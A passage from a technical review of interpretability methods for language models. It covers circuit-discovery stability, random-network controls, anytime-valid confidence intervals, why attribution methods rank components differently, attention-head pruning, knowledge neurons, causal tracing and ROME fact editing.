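| Published average | 0.440 | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The last average covers fewer rows because the agreement prompts were too simple to paraphrase. On the five rows with all three kinds of data, the average overlaps are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Resampled data give much less overlap than fresh datasets, which is odd because fresh datasets also differ from each other by chance, and the bootstrap should approximate that variation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that single connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts, but this doesn't explain why fresh samples should contain less sampling noise. On the name task in Llama-3.2-1B, the average error was 0.66 with resampled data and only 0.15 with fresh datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the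 two experiments probably differ in some other way, such as the size of the datasets or of the circuits.

### Changing the settings

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the scoring method, the way they combined scores across prompts, and what they substituted for a connection's normal output. For each task, they compared seven circuits with the most typical one, which they call the median circuit. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the lowest overlap with this circuit was 0.086 on the year task and 0.071 on the name task.

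The overlap of 0.086 is between a circuit of 10 connections and a median circuit of 28, which share three. Even if all ten had been in the larger circuit, the overlap would have been only 0.36. Some of the disagreement arises because the two methods estimate different quantities. The median circuit uses the median score over prompts, while the other uses the sum. They also replace outputs differently, one with outputs from a corrupted prompt and the other with an average output. When only the replacement differed, the smaller circuit had 16 connections and the overlap was 0.571, or 16 ÷ 28, so all 16 were in the median circuit.

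Some of these circuits may also do nothing. On the name task in the same model, five circuits with between 3 and 12 connections all had an error of 0.69. They share few connections, so their errors would probably differ if the connections mattered much. The circuits are probably too small to carry out the task, with an error close to what it would be if every connection were replaced. In the base model, even a circuit of 448 connections only reduced the error to 0.59. If no small circuit works, the choice among them is nearly arbitrary, and the instability of that choice reveals little about the circuits that would work.

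GPT-2-small has lower errors on the name task, from 0.10 to 0.14. But here too, a circuit of 5 connections had an error of 0.10 and one of 20 had 0.11, even though they have only one connection in common. A low error is weak evidence for a circuit unless we also know the error of an empty circuit or of random circuits of the same size.

Other results suggest more agreement than the overlaps do. Across 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2-small, found with many combinations of data and settings, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared. The same number of random circuits, with just 20 connections each, would have included about 6,000. Seven connections appeared in more than 70% of the circuits. The search seems to find the same small region of the network but include different weaker connections from it. The Jaccard index counts every connection equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge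 that a weighted index might reveal a stable core.

They also say that instability does not rule out a unique answer. Heads A and B have a definite order, but samples of 100 prompts often give the wrong one. Identifiability is the separate question of whether several circuits would fit equally well with unlimited data.

They tentatively propose that a circuit should count as stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of the table's eight rows meets this threshold, the agreement task in GPT-2-small, where EAP-IG with its usual settings finds a circuit of one connection. Two one-connection circuits either match completely or not at all, so a stability figure means little without the circuit's size and error. It also doesn't measure bias. In the one-number model, the slope estimate of the head's deletion effect is always 4, but the true effect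 is 3.

### Random networks and hand-built circuits

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of regions tested, so it found regions whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Portet, Peyrard and Dirupo use this example to argue that researchers should also run interpretability methods on networks with random weights and see what they find.

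Their test repeats the entire analysis on B random networks with the same architecture, and compares some measure of success with the value from the trained network:

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1 ÷ 21, or 0.048, and more networks allow smaller values. For any number of random networks, if the trained network were no different from them, p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. The test thus controls one kind of false positive, in which a researcher credits training with something that the method would also find in an untrained network.

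They tried it on probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than by guessing, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better. Much of the information is already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers, so comparing probes with guessing credits the network with information that was in its input.

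These experiments do not cover component scores, but the test could extend to them. One could compare the largest head score in the trained model with the largest in each random network, which would also account for the number of heads. However, complete randomisation would make the test too easy to pass. A random network gives "John" and "Mary" about the same probability, so patching its heads changes very little in absolute terms, and many heads of a trained model would pass. If one used the recovery formula instead, the denominator would be close to zero. A stricter control would randomise only one block or use a partly trained version of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists both options.

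Random networks show what a method finds when there is nothing to find. Researchers can run the opposite check on circuits they have built into a network by hand, because they know the right answer. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six circuits, some built by hand and others previously discovered in trained Transformers. They set three criteria for an ideal circuit: it performs as well as the full model, the model loses the ability without it, and it contains nothing redundant. The hand-built circuits met these criteria, and the discovered ones met them to varying degrees.

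A hypothesis test of this kind limits how often an unlucky sample leads a researcher to reject a true null hypothesis. How much a pass shows depends on that null hypothesis. If it states that the circuit performs as well as the model, a pass on 20 prompts is weak evidence, because a test on so few prompts would miss a moderate difference. As Méloux and colleagues point out, the tests also take the circuit as fixed. They do not measure how much the circuit would change if the search used other data, and a test on the prompts used in the search would tend to overstate how well the circuit performs.

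### Checking results as they come in

Standard tests and intervals assume that the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. In practice she may run 100, look at the result, run 100 more, and stop when the answer seems clear. Each look adds another opportunity for a false positive, so ten evenly spaced looks raise a test's false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to about 19%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, and the chance that any of these intervals misses the true mean is at most 5%. Statisticians call such intervals anytime-valid because a researcher can check the results as often as they like and stop sampling at any time.

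The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes. For scores between 0 and 1, its half-width after 2,000 prompts is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a similar interval that is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. A second version is much narrower when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the mean, it tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, so the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The interval contains every value for which the capital has not yet reached 20.

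Asiaee applied both versions to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the name task in GPT-2-small. He restored the heads' clean outputs in corrupted prompts and measured the recovery, which averaged between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 prompt pairs, the betting intervals had a half-width of about 0.005. For the 13-head circuit, the betting version needed 102 pairs to establish that mean recovery was at least 0.90, while the simpler version needed 1,875. In a separate check on a small image classifier, with 500 runs and intervals checked after every 10 samples, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

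The guarantee covers one score chosen in advance. Choosing the best of 144 heads requires the Bonferroni correction here too, so the gambler would have to reach 2,880 instead of 20. The method also needs scores within fixed limits, so Asiaee sets recoveries below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Recoveries of 0.4 and 1.6 average 1.0 before this step and 0.7 after it, so the intervals describe a slightly different quantity from ordinary recovery. Both the 3-head and 13-head circuits pass the 0.90 mark, so a pass does not show that a circuit is complete.

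The intervals account for sampling error in the mean of a stated score, over stated populations of inputs and interventions. The score can depend heavily on the choice of interventions. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a simplified version of it while swapping hidden units between images. The two networks gave the same answer in 98.4% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

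## Why two methods rank the same components differently

More prompts reduce sampling noise, but two methods can rank components differently even when both are exact and there is no noise at all. An invented model with three components is enough to show this:

output = min(3, A + B) + C

Three components write the numbers A, B and C. On the prompt under study, A and B are both 3 and C is 1. The part of the model that reads A and B passes on their sum, capped at 3, so the output is 3 + 1 = 4.

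| Method | A | B | C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set one component to zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | How far does the output fall if only this component writes nothing? |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | How strongly does the output respond to a small change here, scaled up to the component's full size? |
| Shapley value, starting from zero | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | What does the component add on average, over every order of switching the components on? |
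| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | What does the component add while all three grow together from zero? |
| Swap in the value from another prompt (A = −3, B = −3 or C = −1) | 3 | 3 | 2 | How far does the output fall if only this component behaves as it does on the other prompt? |
| Set A and B to zero together | 3 (pair) | 3 (pair) | – | How far does the output fall if neither A nor B writes anything? |

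Zeroing A lowers the sum from 6 to 3, which still reaches the limit, so the output stays at 4. The gradient is 0 because a small change in A doesn't change the output while the sum is well above the limit. For the Shapley value, whichever of A and B comes first adds 3 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 1.5. Along the integrated gradients path, the sum reaches the limit halfway, so the average slope is ½ and the score is 3 × ½ = 1.5. If A writes −3, A and B cancel and the output falls to 1.

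Zeroing and the gradient rank C first, while Shapley values, integrated gradients and swapping rank it last, although every number in the table is correct.

The zeroing scores suit an engineer who wants to remove one component, since removing either A or B alone leaves the output unchanged. But if she removes every component that scores 0, she removes both A and B, and the output falls by 3. The gradient gives the same scores as zeroing because the output stays flat from A = 3 to A = 0. The output changes between A = 0 and A = −3, so the gradient wrongly predicts that the swap will have no effect.

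Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the whole output among the components, so the scores sum to 4. They suit someone who wants to know where the output came from, since A and B supply most of it. The two methods agree here because A and B write the same number. If B wrote 1 instead, the Shapley values of A and B would be 2.5 and 0.5, while integrated gradients would give 2.25 and 0.75. Both pairs sum to 3, and nothing in the model determines which division is right.

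### Two estimates of the same circuits

In a real model, such differences mix with estimation error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG and RelP, two fast gradient-based methods, on five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters (two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B). The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, prompts of the Mary and John type, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

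For each task, they scored every attention head and feed-forward block on 1,000 prompts. A task's circuit consists of the components that ranked in the top tenth on at least half of the prompts.

EAP-IG's and RelP's scores on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.23. This overlap is greater than chance, since two circuits that each contained a random tenth of the model would overlap by about 0.05. But each method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP, so the choice of method affected a circuit's contents more than the choice of task did.

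Part of the disagreement is probably estimation error. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG with five steps, and in Arora and colleagues' benchmark integrated gradients did much worse with five steps than with ten. The methods also use different gradients, and RelP's comes only from the corrupted prompt. The 0.36 figure may understate the agreement, because it compares EAP-IG's scores with the absolute values of RelP's. If EAP-IG's scores keep their sign, a component with a large negative score under both methods ranks near the bottom of EAP-IG's list and near the top of RelP's.

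EAP-IG ranks feed-forward blocks very high, which explains much of the overlap between tasks. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 feed-forward blocks among its 700 components, and on addition all 28 were in EAP-IG's top 70. Gemma 2 2B has 26, and they take almost all of the 24 places in its top tenth. If they took all 24, the lists for any two tasks would share at least 22 blocks, an overlap of at least 0.85.

### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

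Li and Subramani call a circuit consistent if the same components recur from prompt to prompt, and specific if it differs meaningfully from the circuits of unrelated tasks. To measure specificity, they set a task's own circuit to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 new prompts. They then zeroed each of the other five tasks' circuits, averaged the resulting drops on the same task, and subtracted that average from the first drop. They repeated everything with single neurons in place of heads and blocks.

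| Measure | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's top tenth that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost with the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Necessity, compared with random controls | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

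Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent but barely specific. Neuron circuits are specific, but the neurons that recur across prompts are only a small part of what scores highly on any one prompt. The averages hide variation across models and tasks. RelP's 5.4 points come almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of about 13 points each, and the neuron circuits for the name prompts did no damage to that task.

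The random controls address the problem that removing any large set of components damages a model somewhat. For each circuit, Li and Subramani drew a random set from the components outside it, with the same number of heads and the same number of blocks. Then

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, 72% without the control set and 27% without the circuit. The circuit's necessity is (72 − 27) ÷ 90 = 0.5. A positive value means that the circuit matters more to the task than other components of the same kind. Testing whether it matters only to this task also requires the comparison with other tasks' circuits.

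For EAP-IG's circuits of heads and blocks, however, no fully matched control can exist. Judging by the sizes and compositions that Li and Subramani list, each of these circuits contains more than half of its model's feed-forward blocks, so too few remain outside it to form a control. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all the feed-forward blocks. The necessity of 0.56 therefore partly reflects the difference between removing many blocks with the circuit and removing few or none with the control.

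This also makes the gap of 0.7 points less surprising, since a model that loses most of its blocks will probably fail at any task. Li and Subramani partly avoid this problem in a further test. They took pairs of stricter circuits, made up of components that scored highly on every prompt, and removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. Removing these usually damaged other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit they came from. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%.

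Neuron circuits don't have the problem with controls, because each model has at least 229,376 neurons and a circuit usually contains at most a few thousand. The evidence that neuron circuits are specific is therefore stronger than the evidence that circuits of heads and blocks aren't specific.

Seventeen components of Llama-3.2-3B, fourteen feed-forward blocks and three attention heads, were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. One of the heads put 76% of its attention on the start-of-text marker, which makes it an attention sink. Addition can depend on such a component even if the component does nothing specific to arithmetic.

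### Logit attribution compared with interventions

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) compares direct logit attribution with both ablation and patching in Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. The prompts contain a mix of 200 B's and C's, followed by 50 A's. The output measure is the logit difference between "various" and "successful", neither of which is a correct answer. The count effect is the change in this difference when the number of B's rises from 50 to 150.

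A head's attribution score is the change in its direct contribution between the two counts. Li and colleagues compared these scores with two interventions at the last position of the prompt:

removal = 1 − |count effect after zeroing the heads| ÷ |count effect|

recovery = 1 − |count effect − change from patching the heads| ÷ |count effect|

For patching, they replaced the heads' outputs with their averages at the other count. Both scores have a maximum of 1, and a patch that overshoots lowers the recovery.

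They drew 500 sets of heads for each of four letter orders and added up the attribution scores in each set. The totals had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablating the set, and 0.76 to 0.88 with the effect of patching it. A high correlation doesn't mean the numbers match, since totals twice as large as the effects would correlate perfectly. If the sets varied in size, larger ones would tend to have larger totals and larger effects, so the correlation could be high even if the methods disagreed about single heads.

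A more practical comparison is to choose heads with each method and then intervene on the chosen set. The table gives the sum of removal and recovery, which is at most 2. The joint search is greedy and adds one head at a time.

| Letter order | Heads chosen | By attribution | By patching single heads | By joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's first | 1 | 1.880 | 1.865 | 1.880 |
| C's first | 12 | 1.352 | 1.285 | 1.414 |
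| Alternating | 3 | 1.765 | 1.695 | 1.830 |
| Random | about 7 | 1.611 | 1.520 | 1.689 |

Attribution chose slightly better sets than patching for every order, but this does not show that it is more accurate, because patching could select only from 192 heads that attribution had already shortlisted. Patching also ranked those heads by recovery in one direction, while the test counted removal as well as recovery in both directions. The joint search matched or beat both methods because it accounted for how heads interact.

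Searching for removal alone gave heads with an average removal of 0.89 and recovery of 0.65, while searching for recovery alone gave heads with an average removal of 0.73 and recovery of 0.90. The two searches therefore found different heads for the same behaviour, much as zeroing and swapping did in the three-component model.

The setting favours direct logit attribution, because all the interventions were at the last position, the only one where that method gives a head a nonzero score.

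In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) chose heads by attribution and tested them by ablation. Their prompts give examples with a hidden operator, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and ask for the result of a new calculation. One example follows the wrong operator. They scored each head by how much this bad example reduced its direct support for the right operator over the wrong one. The highest-scoring heads, which they call susceptible heads, were mostly in late layers.

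A different score multiplied a head's attention to an example by how much the head's output changed when that example was incorrect. The heads it identified, called "vulnerability heads", were mostly in early and middle layers. The table shows the relative change in accuracy (%) after ablating eight heads with the incorrect example present.

| Model | Susceptible heads | Vulnerability heads | Random heads |
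|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.4 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9 | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.3 | 11.1 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 4.6 | −2.6 |

Both scores found heads whose removal improved accuracy, and neither was consistently better. The results support the choice of heads more than the scores themselves, because attribution measured support for the operator's name at one position, while the ablation test measured the accuracy of the model's final numerical answers after it had written out its reasoning. Several of the gains are also small compared with their reported uncertainty of about 1 to 1.5 points.

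Jiao and colleagues argue against using activation patching to find the susceptible heads. Restoring an early head's clean output removes the conflict before late heads have to resolve it, so patching would also flag the early head, which they call a false positive. But the early head does affect the answer, and patching correctly measures its total effect. The result is a false positive only if the goal is to measure the direct effect, which path patching from each head to the logits could also do. Jiao and colleagues report no patching results, so it is unclear how much the two rankings would differ on this task.

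### What must match before two results can be compared

Two published rankings may disagree because of any of seven settings: component size, token position, substitute value, output measure, prompts, averaging and cut-off.

If one study scores large components and another scores small ones, they may disagree about whether tasks share the same components or each task has its own. Li and Subramani found both results in the same models by switching from blocks to neurons. Ranking components of different sizes together causes a related problem, because large ones such as feed-forward blocks can push attention heads out of the top ranks.

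The same heads can appear important in one study and unimportant in another if the studies test them at different token positions. Zeroing the heads that Li and colleagues selected removed 66% to 92% of the count effect at the last position, but intervening on them only at the letter positions removed at most 6%.

Different substitute values can reverse a ranking, as they did for A, B and C and for some component groups in GPT-2-small, but they do not always matter. When Li and Subramani removed circuits of heads and blocks using average outputs instead of zeros, the accuracy losses had a correlation of 0.97 with those measured using zeros. The extra loss from removing a task's own circuit was still small, at 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP.

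When methods measure different outputs, a component may seem to matter for one answer and not for another. The heads that Li and colleagues chose for "various" and "successful" had a removal score of 0.77 for "yes" against "no", but only 0.38 for "cat" against "dog". Heads chosen for "cat" and "dog" scored 0.64. Measuring accuracy can also hide an effect completely. Gemma 2 2B answered only 51% of the true-or-false questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve, so Li and Subramani could hardly lower its accuracy, whichever components they removed.

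Small changes to the prompts can change the scores. The three heads that Li and colleagues chose for alternating letters had a recovery of 0.91 on those prompts. When the B's came first, the same heads had a recovery of −0.47, which is worse than not patching at all. One of the three had a recovery of 0.97 on the B-first prompts when patched alone, so patching the other two as well must have caused the drop.

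Some heads matter on prompts quite different from those used to choose them. Li and colleagues chose eight heads using letter prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answers, then tested them on a task in which the model reads sixteen written reports and says which of two states more of them support. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Zeroing eight heads chosen using the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points.

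Averaging scores across prompts can hide components that matter only for particular prompts. Li and Subramani also scored features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of learned directions, few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2 2B, 256 features scored highly on at least half of the name prompts, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing the top-scoring tenth of features for each prompt made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. A study that averages scores first and a study that examines each prompt could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model needs its highest-scoring features.

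The choice of cut-off affects how consistent or specific a circuit looks. When Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and required a component to appear on 85% of prompts, the circuit of heads and blocks covered an average of 61% of each prompt's top tenth of components. This fell to 39% when they required a component to appear on every prompt. For neurons, keeping the top 30% instead of the top 10% reduced the extra damage from a task's own circuit from 29.4 points to 18.1.

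Readers can seldom correct for such differences using published figures. The most direct check is to rescore one study's selected components under the other study's settings, changing one setting at a time. If the rankings still disagree when all seven settings match, either one of the estimates is inaccurate or the methods divide shared effects differently, as Shapley values and integrated gradients do when A writes 3 and B writes 1.

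## What component scores have shown in language models

Component scores are the main evidence for four claims about language models: many attention heads can be removed, feed-forward blocks store facts, particular heads let a model learn from examples in its prompt, and heads have recognisable functions. Most of the original studies date from 2019 to 2022 and used models far smaller than today's. Later work supports a narrower version of each claim.

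### Removing attention heads

In 2019 two groups scored the heads of translation models. These models have an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation. Some heads work within the encoder, some work within the decoder, and some carry information from the encoder to the decoder. Both groups measured translation quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100.

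In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads one at a time in an English–French translation model with a BLEU score of 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads changed the score by a statistically significant amount when zeroed, and four of those changes were improvements. The largest drop was 0.53 points. They then removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. The score barely fell for most layers, but it fell by 13.56 points for the last layer that links the decoder to the encoder.

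A referee for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, objected that the one-head result was an oracle result because the researchers had used the test data to choose which head to keep (NeurIPS, 2019). When Michel and colleagues chose the head on separate data, the drop in performance was insignificant in half of the translation model's layers and all of BERT's.

To prune heads across the whole model, they ranked them by a gradient score:

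score of h = average over inputs of | (output of h) · (gradient of the loss with respect to that output) |

The gradient score is a first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing a head, with the absolute value taken on each input so that gains and losses on different sentences do not cancel. Removing the lowest-ranked heads had no noticeable effect on quality until 20% of the translation model's heads were gone, or 40% of BERT's on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. After that, quality dropped sharply. The gradient ranking also worked better than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone, which fits the later benchmark result that exact single-component effects can be a poor guide to removing many components at once.

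Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more. They first scored the 48 encoder heads of their models by relevance propagation, which gave a few heads in each layer much higher scores than the rest. Then they multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and continued training with

loss = translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

A larger λ closes more gates. On English–Russian news, 10 of the 48 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model, and on film subtitles, 4 were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU.

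They also put gates on all 144 heads of the news model and trained new models from scratch with only as many heads in each layer as had survived.

| Heads kept | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 (full model) | 29.60 | – |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The pruned models did better every time, so heads that can be removed from a trained model may still have helped it learn. Michel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small German–English model. After one or two passes through the training data, quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, regardless of their scores. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the BLEU score.

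### Why a removable head may still be in use

The two studies' results differ so much partly because Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while the gates closed. The remaining heads could then take on the functions of the removed heads, and some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The result of 10 heads shows how many the task requires after retraining, which may be far fewer than the original model used.

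Heads can compensate for one another even without retraining. In the English–French model, 88 of the 96 encoder heads had no significant effect when removed alone. But BLEU fell to around 30 when Michel and colleagues pruned the encoder's heads together until a fifth remained. If the 88 heads had been unused, removing 77 of them should not have lowered BLEU. The backup heads in GPT-2-small show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

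Recent work on large language models has concentrated on whole attention layers, especially deep ones. *GatePrune* (2025) starts from a 2024 finding that many attention layers are more redundant than feed-forward layers. To explain it, the paper proposes the attention suppression hypothesis, which holds that deep attention layers learn during training to write almost nothing to the residual stream. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the redundancy to heads that use the start-of-text marker as an attention sink, and finds that these heads are concentrated in the higher layers. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) removes the query and key matrices in those layers so that the model can skip computing attention there, then rescales the residual stream to correct for the change in its size.

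A head can have a low deletion score because it writes almost nothing or because other heads can replace it. Only the first kind is close to unused, at least on the text tested. The length of the vector a head writes would usually distinguish the two.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which H heads learn to find F hidden features, and reports that about H − F heads can be removed without much loss. With 16 heads and 6 features, about 10 heads would be spare. The same network would have fewer spare heads on a task with more features, which may be one reason the subtitles needed fewer heads than the news.

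The task can even reverse whether attention or feed-forward layers matter more. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) pruned E5-Mistral, a language model adapted to turn texts into vectors for search. Dropping 16 attention layers reduced the search scores almost to zero on several datasets, while dropping 16 feed-forward layers left the model moderately effective on many of them. A search vector has to summarise a whole text, and only attention moves information between positions in the text. A pruning result for text generation is therefore weak evidence of how much the same layers matter in another use.

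Single deletions, gradient scores and learned gates all support the well-established finding that a trained model can still perform well without many of its attention heads. The number it can lose depends on the task, on whether the model is retrained, and on whether the heads are removed one at a time or together.

### Feed-forward neurons as memories

The view that a neuron is a pattern detector with a fixed output vector, described in the first section, comes largely from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). They call a neuron's input weights its key and its output vector its value. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in the fragments for every sampled neuron. In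 the lower layers the fragments often shared a last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

To interpret the values, they multiplied each output vector by the output vocabulary matrix, as in direct logit attribution, and checked whether the top token was the one that followed the neuron's most activating fragment. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. In the upper layers the share rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% for a random token, but most neurons still failed the test. A layer's top token also usually depended on several neurons together. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any neuron in it.

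None of this involved changing the model, and a pattern such as "ends with substitutes" is not a fact. Researchers still inspect neurons this way, though. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the neurons are almost as easy to interpret as features from a separately trained network.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons BERT uses to recall individual facts. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each neuron at the blank by integrated gradients, using the probability of the right answer as the output measure. The path ran from zero to the neuron's normal activation in 20 steps. They scored several phrasings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them, which left about four of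 the 36,864 neurons per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts of different kinds.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen by the size of their activation had almost no effect.

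The first of these tests is only partly independent of the score. When only one neuron moves along the path, the exact score equals the fall in the answer's probability when that neuron is set to zero. The 20-step score estimates that fall, so the test mainly confirms that the effects survive when about four neurons are set to zero at once. Doubling is a better test because it uses values outside the path on which the score was computed. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.50, a 29% cut leaves 0.355, so most of the support for the fact comes from outside these neurons.

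Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons. The method did much worse on GPT-2 XL in a later comparison in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 28.7% of facts, up from 22.2% before.

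*Darkness Visible* (2026) raises a stronger objection. It applied the scoring method to one layer of a left-to-right language model. On 20 factual prompts, an average of 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons belonged to the same group of 27, about 40 times as many as expected by chance. Several ranked in the top 20 on nearly every prompt, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 to zero raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points. According to the paper, the neurons push the output towards function words such as "the", and attention supplies the facts.

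By Dai and colleagues' definition, zeroing a neuron with a high positive score by itself should lower the answer's probability. The rise must therefore come from interactions among the 20 neurons or from a difference in how the two studies computed or ranked the scores. The studies also selected neurons differently. Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that recurred across phrasings of one fact, and in BERT different kinds of fact rarely shared those neurons. *Darkness Visible* leaves open whether its conclusion holds for BERT, but it shows that a high score in another model may pick out neurons that affect many answers without storing any of them.

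### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues asked which positions and layers carry a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject, such as "The Space Needle", with noise. They then measured how much restoring the original activations recovered the probability of the answer, "Seattle".

Averaged across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the whole stream vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs brought back at most 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs 1.6.

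In a further test they restored the stream at an early layer but held the later feed-forward blocks at that position to their corrupted outputs. This removed most of the recovery from the lowest layers. Freezing attention in the same way had no comparable effect. They concluded that middle feed-forward blocks recall facts about the subject at the subject's last token, and that later attention carries the result to the end of the prompt.

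The peak in GPT-2 XL is in a different location from the knowledge neurons in BERT, which were mostly in the top layers, but the two results do not conflict. Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank, where the model predicts the answer, while Meng and colleagues found their peak at the subject. Neither method would have found the other's site with its own settings. The peak in GPT-2 XL also depends on noise, since it nearly vanished when Zhang and Nanda swapped in a different subject instead of adding noise.

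To test their account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME, that rewrites one fact in one feed-forward block. It treats the block's second matrix W as a memory that returns a vector v when given a key k. The key is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and gradient descent finds a v that makes the model give the new answer. The edit is then

W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

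where C summarises the activations seen in ordinary text, so that the change disturbs other keys as little as possible, and Λ is proportional to v − Wk, the gap between the desired output and the current one. Suppose W has a single row, (2, 7), C is the identity matrix and k is (1, 0). The memory returns 2. If the new value should be 5, the edit adds (3, 0), and W becomes (5, 7). The key (0, 1) still returns 7.

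Editing GPT-2 XL made the new answer more probable than the old one on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, near the layers where the tracing effect had peaked, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

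### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked that inference one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and edited each fact at nine of them. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with a large tracing effect.

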